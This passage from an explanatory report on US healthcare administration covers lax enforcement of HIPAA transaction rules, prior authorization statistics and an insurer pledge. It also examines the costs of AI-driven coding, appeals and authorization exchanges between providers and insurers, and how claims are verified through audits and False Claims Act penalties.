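Suppose repairing its remittance system would cost Northfield $1 million. If CMS catches it, Northfield has to make the repair and pay the maximum fine, for a total of $3.19 million. Even then, waiting is cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 31%. If CMS only ever asks for a corrective action plan, Northfield loses nothing by waiting, because at worst it pays for the same repair later.

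In its letter of May 23, 2018, MGMA similarly argued that providers had little reason to complain and insurers had little incentive to comply, because CMS had not fined anyone for breaking the transaction rules. CMS confirmed in August 2021 that it still hadn't issued a fine. This may well still be true in 2026, but the 2021 statement is the last clear confirmation. CMS's summary of enforcement in 2025 mentions no fines, but it doesn't specify whether CMS has issued any since 2021.

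CMS said in 2021 that fines require careful procedures, mature systems and the right staff, and that it was considering how to bring these together. By then the claim format had been compulsory for almost 18 years. MGMA pointed out that HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA's privacy rules, had issued fines and publicised them, so the law itself can't be the obstacle.

### The missing certificate

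The Affordable Care Act would have made enforcement less dependent on complaints by requiring insurers to certify that their systems complied. Slaughter, a legal editor, describes a penalty of $1 per insured person for each day the certificate was late, up to $20 per person, doubled if the insurer knowingly gave false information. An insurer with a million members could have owed $20 million, about nine times the annual cap on an ordinary fine.

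CMS's *Administrative Simplification* (2013) proposed a rule to carry out the statute's certification requirement, starting with eligibility, claim status, and payments and remittances. Large insurers would have had to submit their evidence by the end of 2015. HHS received about 72 comments and never finalized the rule. Its *Certification of Compliance for Health Plans; Withdrawal* (2017) said that HHS wanted to re-examine the issues commenters had raised. The statute still requires certification, but Thomson Reuters notes that insurers have no way to provide it and face no penalty for failing to.

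### The case for leniency

In May 2003, CMS warned that nobody could send or accept nonstandard transactions after October 16 of that year. When the deadline came, it let organisations making good-faith efforts to comply temporarily keep using the old formats under contingency plans. Version 5010 became compulsory on January 1, 2012, but CMS postponed enforcement twice, eventually to the end of June.

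These delays protected providers as well as insurers. If insurers had rejected every nonstandard claim in October 2003, clinics whose software wasn't ready would have gone unpaid. CMS had told providers that they had the most to lose from rejected claims.

CMS's *Statement of Enforcement Discretion for Referral Certification and Authorization Transaction Standard* (2024) was instead meant to let organisations use FHIR in place of the 278. Strict enforcement would have made organisations that adopted FHIR maintain the 278 too. The exemption covers only systems that meet the 2024 rule, and an insurer can't force a provider to use FHIR. The exemption has no fixed end date. It was still in force in April 2026, according to CMS's *HIPAA Transaction Enforcement Discretion*.

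Leniency also suits honest mistakes. If an insurer corrects a missing identifier within a few weeks, the provider has what it wanted, and a fine might only start a legal fight. CMS retreated from its guidance on payment fees after a processor threatened to sue. CMS calls its approach "a progressive penalty process with the goal of remediation", with fines for "willful and egregious noncompliance".

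Physicians who drafted a resolution for the AMA (2021) objected to this reliance on "voluntary compliance", which they called unique in the federal government. Their objection is strongest for insurers that break the same rule repeatedly. A progressive process is supposed to get tougher each time, but if no insurer ever reaches the final step, a repeat offender is treated much like an insurer that made one mistake.

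CMS may soon have to choose again, because so few insurers are ready for the January FHIR deadline.

### What the published figures reveal

The 2024 rule also uses publicity to pressure insurers. Those it covers had to post their 2025 approval and denial rates by March 31, 2026. Two days later, KFF's *Insurers' Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight* (2026) found that the figures were hard to locate and revealed little. Each insurer combined all medical services into one rate, so readers couldn't tell whether it was denying MRI scans or cancer treatment, or why.

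KFF, a health policy research organisation, then collected the figures from 14 large insurers with about 71 million members. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (KFF, 2026) reports the results for Medicare Advantage (Medicare coverage from private insurers), Medicaid plans run by insurers, and plans on the federal exchange.

| Ordinary requests, 2025 | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid | Federal exchange |
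|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Lowest and highest insurer | 5%, 17% | 2%, 23% | 3%, 25% |
| Appealed denials overturned | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| Median time to decision | 1 day | 1 day | 0.9 days |

Denial rates differ substantially between insurers, but they are easy to misread. Suppose one insurer receives 1,000 requests and denies 5%, while another of the same size receives 200 and denies 25%. Both deny 50 requests, but the insurer with the lower rate required doctors to submit 800 more. KFF found a similar pattern in earlier Medicare Advantage data, where insurers with more requests per member denied a smaller share of them. The 2024 rule requires insurers to report percentages but not the number of requests.

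In April, KFF reported that UnitedHealthcare approved 95% of Medicare Advantage requests, and in August that its parent company denied 17% of ordinary ones. KFF doesn't explain why the figures differ. Part of the reason may be that the rule doesn't specify which requests insurers must include in each percentage.

Better figures are coming. In July 2026 CMS told insurers that it expected them to include the underlying counts, and that a page didn't count as public if nobody could reach it by ordinary navigation. Its April proposal would make the counts compulsory and standardize the calculations, but wouldn't require separate figures for each type of service.

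In 2025, Massachusetts collected more detailed figures, broken down by type of service, and it later banned prior authorization for a range of in-network care. The ban included physical therapy, which was among the services with many requests and high approval rates. The state's figures were useful because a regulator could act on them, whereas federal officials had hoped that patients would use the federal figures to choose an insurer.

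### The insurers' pledge

In June 2025, 58 insurers, by CMS's count, promised to require prior authorization for fewer services, standardize electronic requests, and honor existing approvals for 90 days when a patient changed insurer. They also promised clearer explanations, more answers in real time, and medical review of all clinical denials.

In April 2026 the insurers' trade associations announced an 11% cut in prior-approval requests, equal to 6.5 million requests. This is an estimate, not a count of requests that doctors no longer had to send. Bloomberg Government's *Health Insurers Pare Back Some Prior-Approval Requirements* (2026) explains that insurers had dropped the requirements behind about 11% of the approvals they had demanded in 2024. The 6.5 million assumes that nothing else changed. Slides from AHIP and BCBSA (2026) in June also presented the 11% as the expected reduction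 for 2026.

Hospital advisers told the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA) that they saw no reduction in prior authorization requirements. One of them said in HFMA's *Providers not seeing prior authorization improvement* that some insurers were dropping requirements for certain services and adding them for others. HFMA also cited a late 2025 survey of 191 provider executives in which 74% of health systems reported more authorization delays, though the survey did not measure the number of requirements.

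Both sides could be right. The AMA's figure for a typical physician is 39 requests a week, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). An 11% cut would remove about four of them, which a busy clinic might not notice.

The cut could even make an insurer's published figures look worse. If an insurer denies 12 of every 100 requests and then stops requiring 11 that it always approved, its denial rate rises from 12% to 13.5% although it denies no more care. A reader who saw only the rate might think the insurer had become stricter.

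The pledge is also hard to enforce. Officials had spoken of "public dashboards" to track progress, but Sausser and Rayasam found in July 2026 that none existed. The pledge also doesn't stop an insurer from approving care and later refusing to pay. Sausser and Rayasam describe a New York woman who received a bill for more than $12,000 after her insurer approved inpatient addiction treatment. The insurer said the care she received didn't match what it had approved.

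Some promises are easier to check. Humana told HFMA that it had removed authorization requirements for more than 340 codes, and a clinic can look up each one. The pledge can also cover plans outside the 2024 rule. *Amazon, Google among self-funded employers joining CMS' prior auth pledge* (Minemyer, 2026) reports that five large employers agreed in October 2026 to expand electronic authorization in their self-funded plans. Private employers' self-funded plans cover most workers with insurance through a job and publish no authorization figures.

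### Complaints between parties that need each other

If Elm Street complains about Northfield's late remittances and wins, every clinic that deals with Northfield benefits, but only Elm Street spends the time and risks angering an insurer that covers many of its patients. MGMA's letter gave no examples of retaliation, but fear of it would be enough to stop clinics from complaining.

Complaints are therefore likely to understate violations when the weaker side has to keep dealing with the stronger one. The same would apply to AI agents acting for such parties, since an agent that reports every violation could damage a relationship its principal needs. A regulator would do better to sample the agents' messages and timestamps at random, so that nobody has to make an accusation. Complaints could still help it decide where to look first. In 2018, MGMA similarly asked CMS to begin random audits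 with insurers that had already been the subject of a complaint.

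## What happens when both sides automate

Much of the cost of a claim or an authorization request comes from people reading and writing documents such as the doctor's note, the letter that justifies a scan, the insurer's review, and the appeal. In the past few years, providers and insurers have both begun to give this work to AI. AI reduces the cost of producing each document, but that also makes it cheaper to send more of them.

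### What each side now automates

A provider's AI tools start working during the visit. A scribe records the conversation and drafts the note, which the doctor is supposed to check. A coding tool then reads the record and proposes codes for the claim. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that tools that suggest codes to a human coder are already widespread, and that newer ones can assign codes without one. It cites American Medical Association figures showing that the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

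AI also writes authorization requests. *The Battle of the Bots Comes to Prior Authorization* (Collins, 2026) describes Blue, a product developed by the Indiana sinus surgeon Bradford Bichey. His practice treats patients with hundreds of types of insurance, too many for billing staff to keep up with. If someone says "United" during a visit, Blue writes a document that follows UnitedHealthcare's published requirements. For a nasal endoscopy, the document explains why an ordinary examination was not enough and states that the insurer's exclusions, such as routine screening, do not apply. If an insurer still refuses, Bichey resends the same document and points to the paragraph the insurer overlooked.

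Insurers use AI to sort authorization requests and to look for claims that seem fraudulent or coded too highly. Anirban Gangopadhyay, a founder of the insurer Angle Health, says in Becker's *Where payers stand in the 'AI arms race' with providers* that a person reviews everything the company's AI flags. Original Medicare, which historically has not used prior authorization to control spending, began a trial of it in six states in January 2026, combining AI with human review for a few services prone to waste.

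Doctors often can't tell what an insurer's AI did. Yolanda Troublefield, a surgeon in Massachusetts, requested ear tubes for an eight-year-old with recurrent ear infections, and the insurer refused. The note listed the diagnosis as "recurrent" but used the word "acute" elsewhere, because the child needed an antibiotic that day. Troublefield has little doubt that a language model read only part of the note. That is plausible, but a hurried human reviewer could have made the same mistake.

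In KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that an insurer's AI trained on past decisions could repeat the wrongful denials among them, though Mello's team also found real benefits. Class action lawsuits already accuse insurers of using AI to withhold treatment wrongly.

Both sides expect to save money. Roy and S K reported for Reuters in March 2026 that UnitedHealth expected AI to save it nearly $1 billion that year, while HCA, the largest publicly traded hospital chain, expected to save about $400 million. Neither forecast covers what the company's AI will cost the other side. HCA's finance chief called its tools a response to growing denials and underpayment, while insurers say they need theirs because hospitals bill too aggressively.

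### Fewer dollars per round, more rounds

The Peterson Health Technology Institute's April 2026 report, the best-known attempt to look at both sides together, found that AI may make authorizations cheaper for individual organisations but has not reduced the cost to the system as a whole. Several participants in the institute's workshop had seen "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiply the messages about a single request. One provider complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing".

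The workshop accounts are useful testimony, but the report gives no count of rounds before and after AI. The workshop met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. That probably made them more candid, but it also means outsiders can't check their accounts against their companies' records. According to the report, there is no evidence yet that AI lowers the average cost per claim once the price of the software is included, but this doesn't show that costs have risen.

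Still, arithmetic shows how the participants could be right. The total cost of a case is the number of rounds times the cost per round. The table uses $45 per round for the insurer and $25 for the clinic, the midpoints of the estimates PHTI cites. The numbers of rounds are invented.

| | Rounds | Cost per round | Insurer's cost | Clinic's cost | Total cost of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.2 | $70 | $54 | $30 | $84 |
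| AI, same number of rounds | 1.2 | $35 | $27 | $15 | $42 |
| AI, more rounds | 3 | $35 | $67.50 | $37.50 | $105 |

If AI halves the cost of a round, a case gets cheaper only if it takes less than twice as many rounds as before, so the break-even point is 2.4 rounds. If both sides' tools together cost $10 per case, the break-even point for the two sides combined falls to about 2.1 rounds.

In the last row, both sides are worse off than before AI, but neither would want to give up its tools. If Northfield Health went back to manual review while the case still took three rounds, its cost would rise from $67.50 to $135. Northfield could truthfully report that AI had halved its cost per round, even though its cost per case had risen by a quarter.

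Rounds may increase because the side asking a question pays only part of the cost of answering it. Suppose one more question has a 5% chance of making Elm Street drop a scan that would cost Northfield $600. Asking saves Northfield $30 on average, so it isn't worthwhile if a round costs Northfield $45. If a round costs $22.50, Northfield comes out $7.50 ahead on average, while Elm Street spends $12.50 on a reply.

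Providers can do the same thing with incomplete requests. But AI can also reduce the number of rounds if it puts the right evidence in the first message. Bichey told Collins that because of better documentation, he hadn't had a phone call with an insurer's doctor in two years. Bichey developed the product, so this isn't independent evidence, but the result is plausible for a tool that checks the insurer's rules first.

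### When an appeal is worth sending

Disputing claims was expensive before AI. AHA's *Should You Automate to Resolve Health Claim Denials?* (2025) cites an estimate that providers spent $25.7 billion on claims adjudication in 2023. Becker's reports that insurers initially deny more than 15% of Cleveland Clinic's claims, but less than 2% remain denied after appeals. The clinic's finance chief called the effort unsustainable.

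A provider that cares only about money should contest a denial when

*chance of winning × amount in dispute > cost of contesting.*

An appeal that costs $60 and has a 40% chance of winning is worth filing if the disputed amount is above $150. If AI cuts the cost to $6, the threshold falls to $15.

Weaker appeals also become worthwhile. If Elm Street has only a 10% chance of recovering the $250 that Northfield denied for Dana Reyes's three-dimensional images, the appeal is worth $25 on average, so the clinic should file it if doing so costs $6 but not if it costs $60.

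The effect on joint cost depends on how much the insurer spends on each appeal. The next table uses 1,000 hypothetical denials, of which 600 are for $50, 300 for $250 and 100 for $2,000. Each has a 40% chance of being reversed on appeal. Only the provider has automated, and the insurer still spends $50 to handle each appeal.

| | Appeal costs the provider $60 | Appeal costs the provider $6 |
|---|---|---|
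| Denials worth contesting | 400 | 1,000 |
| Provider's cost | $24,000 | $6,000 |
| Insurer's cost | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint cost | $44,000 | $56,000 |

The provider saves $18,000 and wins about $12,000 more from the small claims. The insurer's extra handling costs exceed the joint saving, so the joint cost rises. If the insurer then buys its own AI and cuts its cost to $25 per appeal, the joint cost falls to $31,000, lower than at the start. So more appeals don't always mean more waste. But this assumes that the insurer denies the same 1,000 claims, and cheaper review might lead it to deny more.

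Cheap appeals also have a benefit that these costs leave out. When contesting a denial costs $60, an insurer can refuse $50 claims, rightly or wrongly, with little fear of an appeal, but it can't when contesting costs $6. Patients may also benefit from faster appeals. Matthew Crowson of Harvard Medical School told Collins that AI can help staff appeal in one business day instead of about seven when, for example, an ear drop isn't on the insurer's list.

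### Higher codes for similar care

AI also affects how much insurers pay for each treatment. An insurer usually pays a hospital a single amount for an inpatient stay, based on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG). A secondary diagnosis such as anemia can move the stay into a higher-paying group. If a coding tool finds a low laboratory value that nobody had recorded as a diagnosis, the hospital may get more money for the same care.

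The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), whose 31 member companies insure more than 100 million people, estimated in September 2026 that more complex coding had cost those companies $942 million. The estimate covers inpatient care in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Secondary diagnoses account for $653 million of it. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial blockages rose 55% between early 2023 and late 2025. The total comes to less than $5 per insured person per year.

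The estimate comes from claims data with patients' identities removed. BCBSA's data arm described how it estimates this kind of cost in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), published in March. The study compares what insurers would pay at the later share of complex stays with what they would have paid if the share had remained at its 2022–23 level. For example, if the share rises from 50% to 55% of 1,000 stays, and a complex stay pays $5,000 more, the extra cost is 50 × $5,000, or $250,000.

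This separates the effect of coding from the effect of rising prices, but it can't show why the share rose. Patients might be sicker, or hospitals might be recording illnesses they used to miss or billing for illnesses the patients don't have. To find out, Wennberg and colleagues looked at anemia after childbirth, which doctors sometimes treat with a blood transfusion. They compared hospitals where this diagnosis had grown by more than 30% to the other hospitals.

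| Share of maternity stays | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anemia diagnosed | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion given | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anemia diagnosed | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion given | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Anemia diagnoses tripled at the first group of hospitals, while transfusions rose by only 0.4 percentage points. BCBSA takes this as a sign that the patients were not much sicker. But RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* points out that BCBSA's analysis assumes this kind of anemia should lead to a transfusion. Doctors can treat milder cases with iron, so the lack of a transfusion doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong.

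The table also gives some support to the claim, made by companies that sell the tools, that their software corrects years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, and roughly half of their increase only brought them level. Under-documentation could explain that half, but it is a less convincing explanation for the other half, which took them well above everyone else.

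One audit suggests that some of the new diagnoses were wrong. A Blue Cross insurer examined maternity cases at a hospital system where the share of maternity stays with an anemia diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases it checked met the clinical criteria. The insurer had chosen one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country and used its own specialist, so the result probably doesn't apply to hospitals in general.

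The American Hospital Association (AHA) has a different explanation, telling CNBC that patients are older and more complex, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the claims about AI coding unsubstantiated and says that hospitals have legal, ethical and contractual duties to code properly. Ageing may matter over a decade, but it can't explain why diagnoses tripled in under three years at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

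The hospitals have the stronger argument about AI's role. A claim doesn't show whether software or a person chose the code, so BCBSA's argument rests mostly on timing and on hospitals' public announcements about their tools. Coding was already becoming more intensive before generative AI. Luke Chalker, who leads data science at BCBSA, told CNBC that several factors contribute and that AI is "playing a role". A colleague accepted that some of the change might be correct coding but thought upcoding (billing for a more serious condition than the patient had) was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). The $942 million is therefore better read as the cost of more intensive coding from all causes than as the cost of AI.

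Accurate codes can also raise spending. The economist Christopher Whaley told CNBC that many of the newly recorded diagnoses are legitimate but that some make no difference to the patient's care. If an insurer set its prices when hospitals recorded half of all anemia cases, and software now finds the rest, the insurer pays more although nobody has lied. Most of the extra money is a transfer to hospitals from insurers, and eventually from employers and patients. Society therefore loses less than $942 million, but it does lose what both sides spend on software and staff to fight over the money.

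### Evidence on AI scribes

Research on scribes is more independent and finds smaller effects. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* compared changes in billing between 698 physicians who adopted a scribe and 867 who did not. It counted relative value units, Medicare's measure of the work and expense a service involves. Adopters billed 1.81 more units per week, worth $3,044 per physician per year according to Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026).

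More visits probably explain over half of the increase in units. Adopters saw 0.80 more patients per week, and an ordinary follow-up visit is worth at least 1.3 units. The increase per visit was only 0.04 units. Insurers denied the same proportion of adopters' claims as of other physicians' claims, so these data show no sign of retaliation.

Scribe companies advertise bigger gains. PHTI cites a case study, distributed by one of them, Suki, in which one health system earned an extra $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the figure from the controlled study. The most complex visits for established patients rose by 5%, and those one level below by 7%. A study by the research firm Trilliant Health also found more intensive coding after hospitals adopted scribes, but it covered only six large hospitals (ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement*).

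In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, clinicians with an AI scribe spent 2.4 minutes less on the health record per appointment than a control group, but they did not see more patients. Vendors increasingly market scribes as a way to raise revenue as well as save time. A *Policy brief* on scribes notes that Doximity now gives its scribe away, so competitors have to offer more than a transcript, and several emphasise coding for billing.

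The effect may grow as more doctors use the tools. Caroline Pearson, who runs PHTI, told Axios in April 2026 that there was no good data yet for 2025, when scribes spread widely, but that she expected a steep rise in complex visits. The accounting firm PwC forecast that employers' medical costs would rise by 9% in 2027 and named providers' use of AI as one of the largest causes, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that labor and supplies account for more of the increase. GAO considers the overall effect on spending uncertain, partly because few independent studies have checked whether the tools are accurate.

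### Automatic code reductions

Some insurers have responded by downcoding, or paying a claim as if the provider had billed a less complex service. PHTI describes algorithms that compare a doctor's codes with those of colleagues who have similar patients, then automatically lower the ones that look too high. If Elm Street bills 60% of its visits at the second-highest level and similar clinics bill 40%, Northfield might pay for some of those visits at the level below.

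Such a comparison takes little effort because nobody has to read the notes, but that also means it can't distinguish a clinic that exaggerates from one that sees sicker patients. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies after protests from doctors and scrutiny from state regulators. Indiana now forbids insurers from lowering a code based on AI alone, according to Collins.

Broad payment cuts can also hurt providers that never bought the tools. Suppose two clinics each earn $1 million from office visits. One installs an AI scribe and bills 5% more, and insurers respond by paying everyone 5% less. The clinic with the scribe earns $997,500, about the same as before, but also has to cover the price of the software. The other earns $950,000 and has a strong reason to buy a scribe too. PHTI warns that the providers without these tools are disproportionately small, rural and independent.

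Workshop participants generally preferred to adjust prices. In the short run, an insurer could pay less for complex visits at practices whose coding intensity suddenly rises. That would spare clinics without a scribe, but it would also penalise a practice that had just corrected years of under-coding. In the longer run, insurers could revise the prices of all services to reflect how AI changes the work involved. That would remove the reward for finding more codes but would take broad agreement on new prices.

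### Approvals that remove rounds

A better use of AI would be to settle the request while the patient is still in the room. In a real-time approval system, software compares the doctor's notes with the insurer's policy and either approves the treatment or shows the doctor what is missing.

UnitedHealth's Optum business is building such a system, and the insurer Highmark is working on another with the scribe company Abridge. The most striking results come from a trial at Cleveland Clinic of a tool from Optum Rx, which manages drug benefits. Appeals fell by 88%, and denials for missing information fell by 68%. Optum reported these results itself, and they come from one health system. The 68% figure doesn't cover denials on medical grounds.

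The drop in voided requests at MultiCare supports the same conclusion. Participating insurers have also pledged to answer at least 80% of electronic requests in real time by 2027, provided the documentation is complete. If they meet that target and the other 20% of cases take three rounds each, the average would be 1.4 rounds. At $35 per round, a case would cost $49, compared with $84 before AI.

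PHTI thinks these pilots are still far from a general system. The pilots work best when the patient clearly meets the criteria and the only problem is a missing document. They help less in the most expensive cases, where the two sides disagree about whether the treatment is necessary.

Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, is more hopeful about the long run. *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (Hughes, 2026) reports that he expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs at first, then produce savings that make it worthwhile. That could happen, but falling software prices alone won't bring it about. Pearson told Axios that nobody currently has an incentive to use AI to remove friction from the system.

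An insurer and a hospital can therefore both report real savings from AI while their combined spending rises. The same could happen to any two opposing parties whose agents can ask another question or file another appeal at little cost. To know whether automation has helped, they would have to add up both sides' costs for each settled case.

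## Checking whether the other side's statements are true

Elm Street Orthopedics tells Northfield Health that Dana Reyes has had six weeks of physical therapy. The message would pass every format test even if Reyes had received no therapy. Northfield can reply that the evidence was insufficient even if nobody there has opened the file. Each side can check some of the other's statements, but insurers have far more ways to check providers than providers have to check insurers.

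### Who sent the claim

Claims identify the provider by a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number that the government issues. CMS checks the NPI registry against death records and postal addresses, which helps keep it up to date but doesn't show whether the holder of a number is a doctor.

David Williams, a personal trainer in Fort Worth, obtained at least 20 of these numbers, according to ProPublica's *Senators Call for Closing Loopholes That Make Health Care Fraud Easy*. ProPublica found that Medicare did not check whether applicants had valid licences. UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Cigna didn't check whether Williams had a medical licence either. He billed them for fitness sessions under inaccurate codes, and they paid more than $3.9 million between 2012 and 2017, according to the Justice Department.

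A genuine identifier can also be used by someone it doesn't belong to. HHS OIG's *The Nation’s Challenge to Combat Durable Medical Equipment Fraud in Medicare* (2026), a white paper from the health department's inspector general, describes suppliers that use stolen physician identifiers to bill for braces and wheelchairs nobody ordered. CMS looks for orders from doctors who have never treated the patient. Fraudsters responded by buying lists that match patients to their doctors, so they could name the patient's own doctor on the order.

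Medicare doesn't routinely tell doctors when a claim names them. HHS OIG suggests that doctors confirm their orders electronically before Medicare pays certain claims. That would catch forged orders, but a doctor who takes kickbacks would presumably confirm false orders.

### Who signed the record

The attachments rule of March 2026 sets a standard for electronic signatures. The signer's software uses a secret key to compute a code from the document, and the recipient checks the code with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the document since it was signed. The signer also can't plausibly deny having signed unless somebody else had the secret key.

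The standard applies only when a provider sends an attachment for a claim and the insurer requires a signature on it. The doctor who wrote the note doesn't have to sign again, because an authorised delegate can sign the package when it goes out. Commenters asked for minimum checks on the signer's identity, but CMS considered that outside the rule. The rule doesn't cover insurers' decisions either, so Northfield doesn't have to sign a denial.

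A signature can't guarantee that an attachment is accurate, because a clerk can sign a false note and the signature will still verify. CMS overstated what signatures can do when it replied to a commenter who thought them unnecessary between organisations that already have contracts. It said that without a signature, nobody can rely on the attachment to be accurate.

### Supporting records

Insurers therefore ask for records. In claims for sleep apnea devices, CMS auditors found files missing a clinical evaluation, evidence of a sleep test or proof of delivery. Auditors can easily spot a missing document, but they can trust the documents in a file only as much as they trust the people who wrote them.

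Northfield may already have better evidence about Reyes than Elm Street could send. If the therapist billed Northfield for six weeks of sessions, Northfield has those claims on file, and they come from someone who gains nothing from the MRI. The claims would be missing if Reyes paid cash or had a different insurer at the time, so Northfield should ask about a missing claim rather than deny the MRI because of it.

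### What Medicare's audits achieved

Medicare pays most claims first and audits a few later. In 2011 it began letting four private firms, each with its own region, challenge hospital stays as unnecessary. A firm's software flagged a claim, the hospital sent its records, and a nurse or coder usually read them. The hospital repaid any overpayment, and the firm kept 9–12.5% of it. At the programme's peak, the firms audited 4% of hospital admissions.

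Firms paid this way pick the claims most likely to contain errors, so simply comparing heavily and lightly audited hospitals would mislead. Maggie Shi's *Monitoring for Waste* (2023) compared neighbouring hospitals on opposite sides of a border between two firms' regions, before and after 2011. Shi predicted each hospital's audit rate from how often the firm audited other hospitals in the same state, so the hospital's own billing habits would not distort the result.

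When the share of admissions audited rose by one percentage point, admissions fell by about 2%. Stays of two days or less, which Medicare was most worried about, fell by 4.6%. The table shows the money involved for each hospital by 2015. In 2014 Medicare offered to give hospitals back part of the money it had reclaimed if they dropped their appeals, so Shi calculated the savings with and without that settlement.

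| Effect per hospital of one more percentage point of audits | With settlement | Without settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's total savings | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Share from stays that hospitals no longer billed | 89% | 72% |
| Medicare's cost of auditing | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Savings per dollar Medicare spent | $24 | $29 |
| Hospital's compliance cost | $455,000 | $455,000 |
| Compliance cost per $1,000 saved | $218 | $178 |

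The return of $24–29 per dollar leaves out what hospitals spent. Together, the two sides spent $543,000 to save Medicare $2.1–2.6 million, or about $4–5 per dollar. That is still a good return, and most of the hospitals' costs came in a single year. When audits increased, more hospitals installed software that compares a patient's record with insurers' coverage rules, which probably accounts for some of those costs.

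Savings like these would not be worthwhile if hospitals were turning away people who needed to be admitted. To test whether they were, Shi used a 2013 rule that stopped auditors from questioning the need for any stay that crossed two midnights, counted from arrival in the emergency department. A patient who arrives at 11 p.m. passes the first midnight after one hour, while one who arrives at 1 a.m. passes it after 23 hours. The later arrival is therefore more likely to face an audit. Patients who arrive after midnight also tend to be older and sicker, so Shi compared the gap between the two groups before and after the rule took effect. This comparison assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the rule, and it had shown no clear trend beforehand.

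In Florida, the rule reduced admissions among patients who arrived just after midnight by 0.7 percentage points, relative to those who arrived just before. Their chance of returning to a hospital within 30 days did not rise, even among moderately ill patients, whose chance of admission fell by up to a quarter. The data did not include deaths, so this is good but incomplete evidence that the audits did no harm. Hospitals mostly kept these patients under observation instead of sending them home, so part of the saving may come from cheaper billing for a similar night in hospital.

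The study is strong evidence that audits change what hospitals bill for, but weaker evidence that they catch lies. The auditors read records that the hospital had written, so they could judge whether a record justified the admission but had little way of knowing whether the record was true.

Auditing after payment also depends on the claimant still being there to repay. A hospital will be, but some equipment suppliers hide behind false owners and disappear. Most equipment suppliers must buy a bond, which typically costs about $1,500 but covers only $50,000. Prosecutors accuse one criminal group of billing Medicare for more than $10 billion through dozens of suppliers. HHS OIG suggests reviewing new suppliers' claims before paying them. This keeps Medicare from paying before a claim is checked, but it also makes honest new suppliers wait for their money.

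### When lying stops paying

Suppose Elm Street bills for a more complex visit than Reyes had and receives an extra $60. Let *g* be the gain from the lie, *q* the chance that an audit exposes it, and *F* the penalty on top of repayment. The clinic keeps *g* if nobody notices and loses *F* if somebody does. On average it makes (1 − *q*)*g* − *qF*, so lying does not pay when

*q*(*g* + *F*) > *g*.

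If a lie gains the clinic $60 and has a 2% chance of being exposed, the penalty must exceed $2,940, or 49 times the gain, to make lying unprofitable. On average, 980 of 1,000 such lies would succeed and earn the clinic $58,800, so the penalties for the other 20 must total more than that.

| Chance of exposure | Penalty needed to deter a $60 lie |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than $540 |
| 4% | More than $1,440 |
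| 2% | More than $2,940 |
| 1% | More than $5,940 |

The chance of exposure, *q*, equals the audit rate only if auditors recognise every false claim they check. If Northfield audits 4% of claims and its auditors recognise half of the false ones they check, *q* is 2%.

Medicare's recovery audits carried no penalty beyond repayment, so *F* was zero. The formula then implies that lying always pays, yet hospitals cut back. One reason is that a hospital has already spent money on the patient. If a stay brings in $5,000 and costs $4,900, the hospital gains $100 if it keeps the payment and loses $4,900 if it must repay it, so a 2% chance of repayment wipes out the expected profit. An invented visit costs nothing to provide, so repayment alone would never deter it.

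Many of the unnecessary admissions were probably mistakes rather than fraud. Shi notes that hospitals took about two years to adjust, whereas crackdowns on Medicare fraud have reduced spending almost immediately.

### Penalties for false claims

For claims on the federal government, the penalty is large enough to make the lie in the example unprofitable. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025) lists the per-claim penalty as $14,308 to $28,619, and the White House budget office kept federal penalties at their 2025 levels for 2026 (OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). Even the minimum is almost five times the $2,940 needed in the example. At that minimum, a $60 lie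 would lose money on average once the chance of a penalty passed about 0.4%.

Violations are hard to prove because the government has to show that the clinic knew the claim was false, and a clinic can often say that it misread a confusing code. The Act also covers only claims on the United States, so if Reyes has insurance through a private employer, Northfield has to rely on its contract with the clinic and on ordinary fraud law.

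Whistleblowers can help prove a statement false by reporting facts that no record contains, such as that a therapy session never took place. They can sue on the government's behalf and typically receive 15–30% of what it recovers. They filed a record 1,297 suits in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Settlements and judgments that year totaled $6.8 billion, mostly from healthcare, and whistleblower suits produced more than $5.3 billion of it. Shi cites an estimate that whistleblower suits deter $7 of spending for every dollar of settlement.

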